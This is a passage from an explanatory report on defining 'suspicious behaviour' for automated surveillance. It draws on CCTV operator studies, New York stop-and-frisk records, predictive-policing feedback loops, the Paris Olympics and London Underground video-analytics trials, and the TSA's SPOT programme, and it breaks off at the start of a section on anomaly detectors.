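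The Savannah figures probably undercount weak hunches and embarrassing reasons, because the officers knew someone was watching them, they explained themselves afterwards, and an observer could ask only about suspicion that showed. But the study also recorded 71 cases in which the officer made no stop, typically because a longer look removed the concern. Police records usually leave out such cases, so a model trained on those records would see very few examples of a suspicious first impression with an innocent explanation.

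### Camera operators

A camera operator's work is closer to a patrol robot's. Operators see silent pictures, can't ask anyone a question, and must choose a few people to watch from thousands. For *CCTV and the Social Structuring of Surveillance*, Norris and Armstrong observed 25 operators in three British control rooms for 592 hours in 1995 and 1996. One room covered the centre of a large city, another an affluent county town, and the third a high street in a poor inner-city borough.

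The researchers recorded 888 "targeted surveillances", in which an operator watched a person or group for more than a minute or someone outside the room, such as the police, had asked for the surveillance. They classified the reason for each, using a broad standard for crime-related reasons. A youth crouching beside a car counted, even if he was probably tying his shoelaces. Even so, they found no obvious reason for watching 36 percent of the people, compared with 30 percent watched for crime-related reasons and 22 percent for disorder.

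Unexplained attention fell very unevenly, as the share of each group that operators watched for no obvious reason shows:

| Group | Watched for no obvious reason |
|---|---|
| Teenagers | 65% |
| People over 30 | 21% |
| Black people | 68% |
| White people | 35% |
| Men | 47% |
| Women | 16% |

Black people were also more likely to become targets than their share of the local population would suggest, according to Statewatch's *UK*, a summary of the research. The ratio ranged from just over one and a half in the inner-city area to two and a half in the county town. The difference would fit the idea that people attract attention where they look out of place. But local population is a rough guide to who is on a shopping street, so the table is stronger evidence than these ratios.

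The field notes show how operators chose whom to watch when they had no suspicious behaviour to judge by. One operator followed a couple through a car park at 3 a.m. because the man had his hood up and it wasn't raining, although it was bitterly cold. Others watched a young Black man with a hold-all enter a clothes shop and waited for him to run out with stolen goods, but he worked there. Operators in all three rooms believed they could recognise troublemakers by their walk, but they variously described it as a raised head with a straight back and a lowered head with a shuffle.

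Policy also affected whom operators watched. In the inner-city room, the police officer who set up the scheme told operators that Black youths were the priority target. In the large city, operators were not to use the cameras for traffic offences or unpaid vehicle tax, because that might spoil the good feeling the cameras were meant to give shoppers. Older and richer offenders therefore had less to fear from the cameras.

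Teenagers and Black people made up a larger share of the people the operators watched than of the people then arrested. Teenagers were 39 percent of those watched but 18 percent of those arrested, and Black people were 32 percent of those watched but 9 percent of those arrested. Arrests are an imperfect measure of guilt because they depend on whether anyone sends an officer, but these figures don't support the operators' choices.

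A model trained on where operators pointed their cameras would also learn to overlook what they neglected. Women were the main target in only 7 percent of cases, and operators watched women for voyeuristic reasons five times as often as to protect them. On one night, operators and police officers watched a couple argue in the street for 25 minutes. The man struck the woman, and nobody sent help, although lesser assaults between men outside nightclubs led to police being sent and arrests being made. In a training set built from records of such nights, the assault would count as an event that needed no response.

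### Reasons that fit almost anyone

New York has the largest written record of suspicion. Its police made 4.4 million stops between January 2004 and June 2012 and were supposed to fill in a form, the UF-250, after each one, with checkboxes for the reasons. The checkboxes had replaced a written account under the settlement of an earlier lawsuit. The city and its opponents had chosen them together to match the case law.

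Officers ticked two boxes most often on the forms from 2004 to 2009, "high crime area" on 55 percent and "furtive movements" on 42 percent, excluding stops that began with a radio message. In the class action that Black and Hispanic New Yorkers brought over these stops, the judge heard officers explain what "furtive movements" meant. One officer listed changing direction, looking over one's shoulder, adjusting a belt, going in and out of a pocket, and stuttering. Another described someone who sits on a bench outside a building, then bends down and quickly stands up again.

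Judge Scheindlin (2013), in *Floyd et al v. The City of New York et al*, held the city liable for unconstitutional stops and for racial discrimination. She found that at least 200,000 stops had lacked reasonable suspicion, and thought the true number was probably much higher. Of all the people stopped, 88 percent were neither arrested nor given a summons. An appeals court later removed her from the case over the appearance of partiality, but the city dropped its appeal in 2014 and her ruling stood.

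The two boxes officers ticked most often were associated with a lower chance of arrest. A stop was 22 percent more likely to end in an arrest if the officer had not ticked "high crime area", and 18 percent more likely if the officer had not ticked "furtive movements". Between 2010 and mid-2012, officers ticked "furtive movements" in 48 percent of stops of Black people, 45 percent of stops of Hispanic people and 40 percent of stops of white people. Scheindlin saw no evidence that Black people move more furtively, and suggested unconscious bias as an explanation.

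Vagueness lets bias in. If nearly every movement can count as furtive, something other than the movement determines whether an officer ticks the box. It may be the street, the hour, the person's clothes or race, or the officer's need for a reason. A video model trained on clips with these labels would learn the visual patterns that distinguish "furtive" people from others. Since their movements would differ so little, the most consistent differences might well be in who they were and where they stood.

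Officers apparently did not check "high crime area" against crime reports, although the phrase sounds more objective because a computer could do so. Fagan and Geller divided New York's police precincts into five groups by crime rate and found that officers ticked the box about equally often in the safest fifth and the most dangerous fifth. The result also held for smaller census areas, so small pockets of crime inside large precincts are unlikely to explain it. One officer testified that his whole precinct was a high-crime area, and another described a robbery pattern that covered all of Queens, a borough of more than two million people.

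Fagan and Geller think that officers had learned *scripts*, ready-made accounts that satisfy a supervisor or a judge but may have little to do with the person stopped. The average number of reasons per stop rose from 3.0 to 3.8 between 2004 and 2012. They acknowledge that better training could explain such an increase, but much of the growth was in vague reasons. Officers cited evasive or furtive behaviour in about 40 percent of stops in 2004 and more than 60 percent in 2011. During one three-month period, an officer named Edgar Gonzalez ticked the same four boxes on 99 percent of his forms. Officers were under pressure to make more stops, and Scheindlin found that their supervisors counted stops without reviewing whether they were lawful.

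To test the idea, Fagan and Geller first predicted the number of stops in each precinct and quarter from its population, racial make-up, social conditions, crime and police strength. They then added the reasons that officers had ticked. If those reasons described specific behaviour, they should have improved the prediction considerably. For five of seven types of suspected crime, the share of variation the model explained rose by 10 percentage points or less. It rose more for drug stops, from 29 to 52 percent, but the box that helped was "drug transaction", which only restates the accusation. The test uses totals for whole precincts, so it can't show what an officer saw in a particular stop. Fagan was not neutral, since he had been the plaintiffs' statistical expert in *Floyd*, but the city's own experts accepted his descriptive figures.

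Police in England and Wales have also kept poor records of suspicion. In 2013 their inspectorate, HMIC, examined stop-and-search records and found that 27 percent did not include sufficient grounds for a lawful search. Such records can still be useful for answering narrower questions. Researchers have used the New York forms to work out which of the reasons officers ticked preceded the discovery of a weapon, which is very different from training a model to imitate the stops.

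### Residents as a source of labels

Doorbell cameras also bring residents' suspicions to the police. Ring, Amazon's doorbell-camera business, runs the Neighbors app, where residents post clips and warnings. In *The Cop in Your Neighbor's Doorbell*, Calacci, Shen and Pentland study how people use the app. They note that companies market such cameras as a way to record "suspicious activity" and share it with neighbours, and that the cameras have grown into an opaque surveillance network that thousands of US police agencies use.

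These posts would be a convenient source for a developer who needs thousands of examples of suspicious behaviour, since each pairs a video with a label. But unlike officers, residents don't have to give a reason for the label, and mistakes may never be corrected. A resident who posts a clip of a stranger on the porch may never learn that the person was reading the meter or had the wrong address. Many of the labels would record only that the resident did not recognise someone, and who seems unfamiliar depends on who already lives on the street. The clips also come only from homes with cameras, so the number of posts from an area would partly reflect how many residents have bought doorbell cameras.

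Some posts describe an act, such as a man trying car doors, and a developer could keep the description while discarding the poster's opinion of him.

### How records confirm themselves

Biased records can do further harm when police use them to decide where to patrol next. Officers go where past records show crime and record some of the offences they find there, while similar offences elsewhere go unrecorded because no officer is present. The new entries then appear to confirm that the patrols went to the right place.

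Suppose a city has two districts, North and South, with the same amount of crime. The city has recorded 60 offences in North and 40 in South, only because North used to have more patrols. It has ten patrols, and each finds five offences a week wherever it goes. The city could divide the patrols in proportion to the records, or send them all to the district with the most recorded crime. The table shows the total records for North and South under each plan, with North's share in brackets.

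| | Patrols in proportion to records | All patrols to the top district |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 and 40 (60%) | 60 and 40 (60%) |
| After week 1 | 90 and 60 (60%) | 110 and 40 (73%) |
| After week 2 | 120 and 80 (60%) | 160 and 40 (80%) |
| After week 3 | 150 and 100 (60%) | 210 and 40 (84%) |

The proportional plan never corrects the original error, however much data the city collects. The other plan makes it worse every week, and by the third week South looks almost free of crime because nobody has been there.

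*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign et al., 2018) models this process as an urn of coloured balls, a standard device in probability theory, with one colour for each district. Every day the police draw a ball at random, patrol that district and put the ball back. If they find a crime, they add another ball of the same colour, which makes a return visit more likely. When two districts have equal crime rates, the mix of colours settles at a level that depends on the starting balls and early luck. When the rates differ even slightly, the district with the higher rate eventually receives nearly all the patrols. If South had 20 percent more crime than North, it would end up with almost every patrol, although a fair allocation might give it only somewhat more than North.

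Their remedy gives a discovery less weight when the police were already likely to be in that district. In the example above, a simple version divides offences found by patrols sent. In the first week of the proportional plan, six patrols found 30 offences in North and four found 20 in South, which is five per patrol in both. The calculation requires a record of *exposure*, meaning how often anyone observed a place or group, and it fails for a district that receives no patrols.

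In *To Predict and Serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) simulated the use of PredPol, a commercial program that forecasts where crime will occur, by applying its published algorithm to police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. For comparison, they used a national survey and population data to estimate where drug users lived. Estimated drug use was spread across the city, but the algorithm repeatedly selected areas where police had already made many drug arrests, mostly poorer and non-white ones. It would have directed patrols at Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar in both groups. When Lum and Isaac assumed that extra patrols would raise recorded crime in the selected areas by 20 percent, the algorithm's forecasts favored those areas more and more strongly.

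The Oakland result comes from a simulation, and a survey of drug use is weak evidence of where people sell drugs. Drug possession is also close to a worst case, because there is seldom a victim to report it and the police learn of it mainly by looking. Ensign and colleagues found that reports from the public weaken the feedback but don't remove it if the data also include crimes the police discover themselves.

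A patrol robot can start the same loop even where there is no crime. If the operator of the imaginary car-park robot doubles its patrols at one garage, the robot will pass about twice as many people there and raise about twice as many false alerts. An operator who counts alerts instead of confirmed incidents would conclude that the garage had become more dangerous and might send the robot there even more often.

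### How much of the difference is real

Differences in police records may also reflect real differences in crime or in how often residents ask for help. In *Floyd*, New York City argued that its stops reflected differences in crime. Black and Hispanic people were 87 percent of those stopped in 2011 and 2012, and the city pointed out that they were also about 83 percent of known crime suspects and 90 percent of suspects in violent crimes. Its experts argued that unbiased officers would stop each group in proportion to its share of suspects.

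Scheindlin rejected the comparison because almost nine in ten of the people stopped had apparently done nothing wrong, and there is no reason to expect innocent people to resemble the local criminal population. Only 13 percent of stops relied on a suspect's description. The suspect data were also incomplete. Even after the city's experts added arrest records, they knew the offender's race in only about 63 percent of all crimes and 22 percent of serious property crimes.

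Scheindlin preferred Fagan's benchmark, which combined local population with local crime rates to allow for heavier policing where there is more crime. After this adjustment for crime, police still made more stops in areas with more Black and Hispanic residents. Within an area, they were also more likely to stop Black and Hispanic people than white people, even where crime was low or most residents were white. This is good evidence that crime did not explain the whole difference in stops, though it does not show that offending is equal everywhere. Scheindlin accepted that police will concentrate on high-crime areas and that residents there benefit.

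Norris and Armstrong argue that official crime statistics partly reflect where the police look. They cite surveys in which young people report their own offences, and in which differences by race and class disappear. Such surveys are more informative about common minor offences than about robbery or murder, and some people will not answer honestly. The surveys weaken the case for treating arrest records as representative of all crime, but they can't establish that serious violence is evenly spread across race and class.

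Whether a difference in patrol records reflects a real difference in crime will vary with the offence, and a buyer can often check it against evidence that doesn't depend on patrols. Car owners report smashed windows whether or not a robot was in the garage, and insurers often require a police report. Victim surveys count some crimes that people never reported. Homicide counts and hospital records of stab wounds also depend little on where officers were. If these sources and the patrol records both show three times as many break-ins at one garage as at another, the difference is probably real. If only the patrol records show it, heavier patrolling is the more likely explanation.

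Calls for help are harder to interpret because they mix victims' reports with residents' suspicions. An operator could separate calls that describe an offence from calls that only describe a person, then check how many of each the responding officers confirmed.

Random observation would provide the most direct evidence. An operator could send the robot to random places for a small share of its hours and have reviewers examine a random sample of video in which the system flagged nobody. Comparing how often alerts prove correct for different groups can also help, though that comparison can mislead. None of these methods works if the operator keeps only the alerts.

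### Inputs and labels that need justification

Before adding any of the following to a suspicion specification or a training set, the designer should be able to explain what it measures and why it points to the offence in question.

- Past stops show whom officers chose to stop. They need a recorded reason specific enough that it would not fit most passers-by, and a known outcome.
- Arrests can result from something unrelated to the original suspicion. In New York in 2012, 16 percent of arrests after stops were for marijuana possession, and others followed from old warrants. An arrest is a usable label only if it was for the suspected offence and the evidence held up.
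- Neighbourhood needs recent figures for the particular offence, from sources that don't depend on patrols, for an area as small as a single garage. A label for a whole precinct is too coarse.
- Dress, including hoods, caps and work clothes, needs a link to a specific suspect's description. An operator's belief that thieves wear hoods is not enough, particularly in winter.
- Loitering needs a stated time and place, and evidence that people who stay that long there commit the suspected offence more often than others.
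- Reports by residents need a description of an act. Where a post says only that a stranger looked suspicious, the designer has no way to tell what the label means.

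## Defining suspicion by a fixed list of events or signs

A designer can list in advance what should trigger an alert, instead of having the system learn suspicion from old records. Guards, judges and the people on camera can then read the list and object to an entry, and each alert has a reason that someone chose deliberately. The list's usefulness depends on how specific its entries are. Software can detect a person on a railway track, but "appears nervous" leaves nearly all the judgment to whoever applies it. Public bodies in France, London and the United States have used such lists, with the French ones the most specific and the American ones the vaguest, and researchers have derived another from New York's stop records.

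### Eight events at the Paris Olympics

Ahead of the 2024 Olympics, France passed a law that allowed software to analyse live video from fixed cameras and drones at large sporting, recreational and cultural events. The software could look only for "predetermined events", and a decree named eight of them:

- an abandoned object
- a weapon, carried or in use
- a person or vehicle moving against the normal direction of traffic
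- a person or vehicle in a forbidden or sensitive area
- a person on the ground after a fall
- a crowd surge
- too many people in one place
- the start of a fire

Officials chose the eight events from a national analysis of risks to the Games, which ranked lone gunmen, unattended bags, intruders and dangerous crowding among the most serious. The law banned face recognition, all other biometric identification and any link to other databases of personal data. An alert could draw an operator's attention to one of these events, but it could not by itself justify a decision about anyone. The software could report an abandoned bag, for example, but could not search for its owner.

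None of these entries depends on a person's mood, looks or intentions. *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), by the Comité d'évaluation that the same law created, reports that the software still handled some of them badly. The table gives the main counts, which cover the Olympics for the metro operator RATP, the Paralympics for the Paris police, and 56 days of the trial for the national railway, SNCF. An alert counts as false if the software misread the picture.

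| Event | Operator | Alerts | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too many people | Paris police | 401 | 42 (10%) |
| Too many people | RATP | 346 | 41 (12%) |
| Forbidden area | RATP | 1,546 | 324 (21%) |
| Forbidden area | SNCF | 893 | 233 (26%) |
| Wrong direction | Paris police | 21 | 0 |
| Crowd surge | Paris police | 2 | 0 |
| Fire | Paris police | 7 | 3 (43%) |
| Abandoned object | SNCF | 629 | 423 (67%) |
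| Abandoned object | RATP | 193 | 151 (78%) |

Intrusion is the easiest event on the list to turn into a rule. Someone draws a zone on the image, and the software checks whether a body is inside it. The software still makes mistakes because the image is flat. If the zone covers a railway track, for example, the head and chest of a passenger on the platform can appear to be inside it.

Abandoned objects are harder to detect because the software has to determine whether a bag belongs to anyone nearby. The owner may be outside the picture, sitting down, or wearing clothes the colour of the wall. During the Olympics, the SNCF received 270 alerts for abandoned objects. Of these, 168 were false, mostly because of station furniture, puddles and reflections. Another 81 correctly identified unattended cleaning equipment. The railway considered the remaining 21, or 8 percent, relevant. The software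 also classified people who sat still, notably homeless people, as abandoned objects, even though the entry mentions no personal characteristic.

Car headlights, illuminated signs and fountains at sunset set off the fire detector. The Paris police gave up on detecting falls before the Games because the software confused people with objects of a similar size. Only Cannes tested weapon detection. At its film festival, the software flagged people who stretched out an arm or scratched their nose, and it missed some guns that police officers wore close to their bodies. Results improved later in the year with lower cameras and better settings. Only one alert sent Cannes officers to the scene, where they found a blunt sword somebody had won at a funfair.

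Even correct alerts were seldom useful. During the Olympics, the metro's software issued 2,085 alerts, of which 1,569 were correct. Staff passed 14 of the correct ones to the command post. One reason was that security teams already filled the stations, so the software might be more useful in an ordinary month. The number of events it missed is unknown, because the operators rarely had someone watch all of the same video and compare the results with the alerts. The Comité d'évaluation had wanted staff to test for missed events by staging abandoned bags and intrusions.

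The trial was due to end on March 31, 2025. Parliament tried to extend it through a law on transport security, but the Constitutional Council ruled in April 2025 that the extension had no connection with the original bill, according to a court filing by the digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net (2025). Parliament later revived the trial until 2027, citing the 2030 Winter Olympics. A security law called RIPOST has now extended it to 2030, according to La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), and the Constitutional Council upheld most of that law on August 14, 2026 (RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026)). Officials can now authorise the software even when there is no concert or match, around public buildings and other places especially exposed to terrorism or serious violence. Each authorisation lasts up to three months, and officials can renew it for as long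 as the threat lasts. La Quadrature du Net, which campaigns against the technology, expects this use to become nearly permanent in practice.

A short list of events therefore doesn't limit where or for how long the software runs, and people press for additions to the list. Staff who took part in the trial asked to add fights, vandalism, unlicensed street vendors and automatic searches for a particular person, among other things. A bill in the Assemblée nationale would have let shops use software to detect "predetermined events" that may reveal a risk of theft. The wording is almost the same as in the Olympics law, but the events would have to be defined much more loosely, because a fire is plainly visible while a theft may look like a customer putting a hand into a bag. Legislators dropped a similar amendment from RIPOST.

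### Proxies at a London station

Transport for London (TfL) tested a longer list at Willesden Green, an Underground station, from October 2022 to September 2023. The software analysed footage from the station's existing cameras and sent alerts to supervisors on a desktop computer or an iPad. Staff and specialists began with 77 possible uses and settled on 11, according to *Smart Stations*, TfL's report on the trial.

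Many of these concerned things that a camera can't see, such as distress or aggression, so TfL needed a proxy for each, a measurable sign that stands in for it. Its specialists based some of the time limits on how people had behaved before suicide attempts elsewhere on the network.

| Concern | What the software looked for | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger safety, including suicide risk | Standing over the platform's yellow line for more than 30 seconds | 2,194 |
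| Passenger safety, including suicide risk | Sitting on a bench for more than 10 minutes | 1,953 |
| Passenger safety, including suicide risk | Staying in a "safeguarding area" for more than 10 minutes | 433 |
| Passenger safety, including suicide risk | Staying in the ticket hall for more than 15 minutes | 20 |
| Aggression | Raised arms | 66 |
| Unfolded bicycles and e-scooters | The shape of the vehicle | 644 |
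| Weapons | The shape of a gun or blade | 6 |

"Loitering" on this list is a reason to check whether someone is all right, but in a security company's brochure it usually suggests a thief. If an entry doesn't name the harm, the guard has to guess whether to help the person or watch them.

TfL lacked the training data to detect aggression, so its system detected raised arms instead. People also raise their arms to wave or to put on a coat. The system produced 66 alerts during the trial, including some from TfL's own simulations. The station had no reported workplace violence in that time, so none of the alerts can have led staff to a reported attack on a colleague. TfL also found a use for the trigger that doesn't require assumptions about how aggressive people move. Staff who felt threatened and couldn't reach a radio could raise both arms to call for help.

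Other triggers also flagged innocent people. The software could not tell an e-scooter from a child's scooter, and TfL eventually switched the e-scooter trigger off. The trigger for a person on the floor detected passengers who had fallen, but also rough sleepers and people begging at the entrances. Train drivers set off the unauthorised-access alert whenever they walked through a platform-end gate after emptying a train. This happened so often that TfL removed one gate from the system.

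Fare evasion produced the most alerts, more than 26,000 in 11 months. One of its signs was "tailgating", when two people pass through a ticket gate together. Alerts rose sharply at school travel times because parents were taking their children through the gates with them. Transport for London set the software to ignore anyone shorter than the gate, which excluded most children but would presumably also exempt a very short adult who did not pay.

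Fare evasion also shows how the consequences of an entry can change while its trigger hardly does. At first, the trial blurred faces and alerts were used for statistics. When TfL extended the trial for a second six months, it removed the blurring for suspected fare evaders and tried to link incidents involving the same person, so that inspectors could come to the station and stop repeat offenders. An alert could then have led to someone being identified, but too few staff filed the necessary reports to produce a case.

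Supervisors received about 19,000 alerts over the year, or some 55 a day, and acknowledged just over 60 percent of them. They could mark an alert as invalid, as valid with action required, or as valid with no action required. The last option is worth copying because it records alerts that are accurate but not useful. TfL's litter trigger had this problem: it correctly detected newspapers and paper cups, but staff grew so frustrated with the alerts that TfL turned it off.

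### Points for looking nervous

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at American airports, relied much more on guesswork. Its programme Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT) sent officers to watch checkpoint queues for signs of stress, fear and deception, and assigned points to each sign. Passengers with enough points went to extra screening, where officers questioned them and searched their bags. If the total was higher still, officers called the police.

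The TSA kept the list secret, but the news site The Intercept published a leaked copy in 2015. Signs of stress were worth one point, signs of fear two and signs of deception three. Whistling or exaggerated yawning on the way to the checkpoint added a point, and being part of an older married couple subtracted points.

Adding up points in this way counts each sign as separate evidence, even though several signs often have the same cause. A passenger who is afraid of flying may sweat, blink quickly and yawn because of that fear, and would get points for each. The total then overstates the evidence, because the officer has learned only that the passenger is nervous, as many passengers are.

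The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, first reviewed SPOT in 2010. About two billion passengers boarded at airports with the programme between May 2004 and August 2008. Officers sent roughly 152,000 of them to extra screening and referred about 14,100 to the police, who arrested 1,083, or 0.7 percent of those sent to extra screening. The largest group of arrests, 39 percent, concerned immigration status, and there was no known case of SPOT leading officers to a terrorist. At least 16 people later linked to terrorist plots had passed through SPOT airports, on at least 23 occasions, though GAO could not establish whether behaviour officers could have seen them.

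The TSA had no successes to compare with the failures, so it could not learn from these results which signs pointed to terrorism. The figures don't show whether the signs work, because terrorists are so rare among air passengers that even an excellent method might catch none in four years. The TSA could also argue that the programme deterred some terrorists.

The Department of Homeland Security, the TSA's parent department, therefore tested SPOT against other outcomes, including arrests, false documents and prohibited items. Its 2011 validation study compared passengers officers picked using the list with passengers picked at random. Officials told Congress that SPOT was nine times as likely as random selection to identify a high-risk traveller.

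GAO disputed this in a second review in 2013. The officers knew which passengers they had selected for their behaviour and which were in the random sample, so they may have questioned and searched the first group more thoroughly. The study also used SPOT records that GAO had already judged potentially unreliable. GAO cited reviews of more than 400 earlier studies in which people detected lies from behaviour about as well as chance, or slightly better. It also found that some officers using the same list referred nobody in 160 hours of work, while others referred as many as 26 passengers.

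The department rejected GAO's advice to limit funding, arguing that laboratory studies of lying are a poor model for people with a lot to lose at an airport. That is a fair objection, but it doesn't strengthen the validation study. Even if the ninefold figure is right, it would show only that officers choose better than random selection would, not that yawning is a meaningful sign. The officers might do better by noticing badly forged passports, for example.

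By 2017 the TSA had cut the list to 36 signs. GAO examined the 178 sources the agency cited for them and found that 175 offered no valid evidence for the sign they were cited to support. For 28 of the 36 signs, the agency had no valid evidence. A camera could count blinks and yawns much more consistently than an officer, but that would only remove the variation between officers, without making a yawn any better at predicting an attack.

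### Weights taken from past stops

If experts can't say which signs matter, it may be possible to find out from past outcomes. In *Precinct or Prejudice?* (2016), Sharad Goel, Justin Rao and Ravi Shroff studied about 760,000 stops that New York police made between 2008 and 2012 because they suspected someone of carrying an illegal weapon. Their model used the forms that officers filled in to predict whether a stop would uncover a weapon.

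The model is a logistic regression, a standard way of estimating a probability from several facts at once:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability that the stop uncovers a weapon, and p / (1 − p) is that probability expressed as odds. Each x stands for a fact known before the search, and is 1 if the fact applies and 0 if it doesn't. The weight b is how much that fact raises or lowers the logarithm of the odds, and a is the logarithm of the odds when every x is 0. A computer finds the weights that best fit past stops. The full model used thousands of such terms, covering the officer's reasons, the place, the time and the person stopped. The researchers tested it on later stops that they had not used to fit it.

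In more than 40 percent of the stops, the estimated chance of finding a weapon was below 1 percent. The 6 percent of stops with the highest estimates accounted for more than half of the weapons officers found, most of which were knives. If officers made 10,000 such stops and found 300 weapons, roughly New York's rate at the time, the 600 stops with the highest estimates would yield about 150 weapons, or one in every four stops. The other 9,400 would yield the remaining 150, or one in every 63 stops.

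Officers can't calculate a model with thousands of terms on the street, so Goel, Rao and Shroff reduced it to three reasons with rounded weights. A suspicious object in plain view, such as a pry bar, counts for three points. A suspicious bulge counts for one, as do the sights and sounds of crime, such as a ringing alarm. The officer compares the total with a cut-off for the area. The short version worked nearly as well as the full model.

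Take a man who carries a pry bar near a ringing alarm. He scores 3 + 1 = 4, and with a cut-off of 3 the officer would stop him. A man with only a bulge in his jacket scores 1 and walks on. A man whose movements seem furtive in a high-crime area scores 0, because neither of New York's two favourite reasons is on the list. The points can also be read as odds. If each point doubled the odds and the starting probability were 1 percent, one point would raise it to about 2 percent and four points to about 14 percent. (The doubling, the starting probability and the cut-off are invented for the example.)

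This list improves on SPOT because its weights come from outcomes and because the model estimates them jointly, so two signs that tend to occur together don't automatically count twice. But Goel, Rao and Shroff could study only people officers had already stopped, so the weights may not hold for everyone else on the street.

Suppose 1,000 people walk past with a visible bulge under their jackets, and 10 of them carry an illegal weapon. Officers stop 50 who also seem to be hiding the bulge, and find five weapons. A score based on the officers' forms would give anyone with a bulge a 10 percent chance of carrying a weapon, but the true figure is 1 percent. A robot that applied this score to all passers-by would also flag the other 950 people, because it would not check whether they seemed to be hiding the bulge, which is what made the officers' choices better than average.

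Officers also filled in the forms after the stop. An officer who had just found a knife may be more likely to remember a suspicious bulge, which would inflate the weight the score gives to bulges. The entry "suspicious object" also uses the word that the list was supposed to define. The score can therefore help show officers which of their own stops are likely to be pointless. It can also suggest entries for a patrol robot's list, but each would need testing on people whom nobody had stopped.

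### How to write an entry

The failures at the stations and airports suggest a procedure for writing each entry on a list.

1. *Name an act that a camera can see.* Give the place, the hours and any duration or count. Two people who watch the same clip separately should agree on whether the act occurred. They would probably agree about a person on a railway track and disagree about a furtive glance.
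2. *Give the harm that the act signals, and the reason for the link.* Sitting on a platform bench for ten minutes can be a reason for concern about suicide because TfL had studied earlier attempts. Without a reason of that kind, the entry records a habit of the person who wrote it.
3. *List the innocent explanations.* Staff on site should contribute, since they know that drivers use the platform gates and that parents take children through on one ticket. Where a visible detail would confirm an innocent explanation, such as a uniform or car lights flashing in response to a key, add it as an exception.
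4. *State the excluded cues.* These include skin colour, age, sex, clothing and signs of poverty. The exclusion has to cover what the software measures as well as what the entry says, because a detector may respond to clothing even if nobody asked it to.
5. *Test the proxy.* Staff should stage the act repeatedly, with different people, clothes and light, to see how often the software misses it. They should then run the entry on several weeks of ordinary video and watch everything that it flags. The staged acts reveal misses and the ordinary video reveals false alerts, so neither can replace the other.

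The table applies this to two entries for the imaginary city's car park. In a month, 400 people use the car park, and two of them are thieves. The test results are invented.

| | Loitering | Trying several car doors |
|---|---|---|
| Observable act | A person stays near parked cars for more than 15 minutes between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. without getting into one | A person pulls the door handles of three or more cars within ten minutes |
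| Harm and link | Theft from a car, but the link is weak because a theft takes seconds | Theft from a car, because thieves look for unlocked doors |
| Innocent explanations | Waiting for a lift, a long phone call, a breakdown, having nowhere to sleep | Looking for one's own car among similar ones, an attendant checking doors, a child playing |
| Exceptions | Staff in uniform | Staff in uniform; a car that unlocks for the person |
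| Excluded cues | Skin colour, age, sex, clothing, bags or bedding | Skin colour, age, sex, clothing, way of walking |
| People flagged in the test month | 25, including one thief | Two, including one thief |

One in 25 alerts from the loitering entry is correct, and most of the people it flags are waiting for something. A longer time limit would reduce the number of alerts, but the people still flagged would be no more likely to be thieves. The city should remove loitering from its list of signs of theft. It could add a separate entry for people lying on the ground in freezing weather, to get them help.

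Trying several doors is a much better entry for the list. The act is visible, few people do it by accident, and an officer could repeat the description to a judge. Two alerts in a month are too few to establish a hit rate, so the city would have to keep checking the alerts. It would also have to use the staged tests to confirm that the camera can see a hand on a door handle from the robot's usual distance.

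### What a narrow list misses

The man who bends towards a car window for 90 seconds matches neither entry, so the robot drives past him. That is the right result if he has locked his keys inside, but the robot misses a crime in progress if he is the second thief, who breaks one window and leaves.

Any list has such gaps, because the people who write it can include only what they have thought of. They can also fail to plan for the right places. When crowding caused problems at the Gare de Lyon in Paris on July 30, 2024, the SNCF had software that could detect excessive density, but none of the cameras set up for it covered the crowd. A thief who knows the list can also avoid detection by trying two handles in each garage instead of three. Keeping the list secret is a poor remedy, because the TSA's list leaked anyway, and while it was secret few outsiders could object that it included yawning.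 A city could instead publish the act and the harm, and share the exact counts and time limits only with its staff and outside reviewers.

A catch-all entry such as "any other unusual behaviour", added to close the list's gaps, would specify no observable act or harm. Operators would apply it to whatever they already found odd, much as New York's officers did with "furtive movements". Leaving the open-ended judgement to a trained model raises similar questions.

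How serious a gap in the list is depends on the harm it lets through. A missed theft from a car causes a limited loss and leaves a record, because the owner finds the broken window and reports it. Each month the city can compare those reports with the robot's alerts, watch the video of the thefts it missed, and check whether an observable act preceded them. If several thieves shone a torch into one car after another, that act is a candidate for the list and should go through the same five steps. Missing a gunman is far worse, and a city might reasonably accept many more false alerts to avoid it. It would still need a detector that responds to guns, and people at the Cannes festival set off a gun detector by scratching their noses.

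## Letting a trained model judge what is suspicious

A trained model could fill the gaps in a fixed list, because nobody has to think of every act in advance. An anomaly detector learns what a place usually looks like and flags whatever differs. A vision-language model processes images and text together, so an operator can ask about a scene in plain English and get an answer in words. An officer who acts on either kind of alert still needs to be able to cite facts, so a buyer has to ask what reason each alert can include and whether anyone can check it.

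### Learning what is normal

An anomaly detector for the imaginary city's car park would work roughly like this:

1. Engineers collect several weeks of footage and assume that nearly all of it is normal.
2. They train a neural network to compress each clip into a short set of numbers that captures what most clips have in common.
3. The network gives each new clip a score for how badly it fits.
4. The system raises an alert when the score exceeds a threshold.

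Livanos and Davidson (2024), in *Foundations for Unfairness in Anomaly Detection*, describe two common ways to calculate the score. An autoencoder compresses a picture x, rebuilds it as x̂, and measures the difference between the two:

s(x) = ‖x − x̂‖²

The network has had the most practice with common sights, so it will rebuild an empty parking bay well and a forklift truck badly. A one-class detector instead learns to place all normal clips close to a central point c. The score is the squared distance from that point, where φ(x) is the position that the network gives to x:

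s(x) = ‖φ(x) − c‖²

Suppose a one-class detector measures only how slowly visitors walk and how long they stay, each in units above the average, and adds the squares of the two numbers. A woman with a walking frame is three units slower than average and stays four units longer, so she scores 3² + 4² = 25. A thief walks at the average pace, breaks one window and leaves after staying one unit longer than average, for a score of 0² + 1² = 1. If the system flags scores above 9, it flags the woman but not the thief.

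A real network uses far more measurements and might react to the broken glass. But neither formula measures crime or harm, and most rare sights in a car park are innocent, such as a man carrying a ladder or a family in wedding clothes. If thieves came every night while the engineers were collecting footage, the network would learn to treat theft as normal. And if the operator sets the threshold to flag the strangest 1 percent of clips, the system will produce alerts even in a month without crime.

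### How people become anomalies

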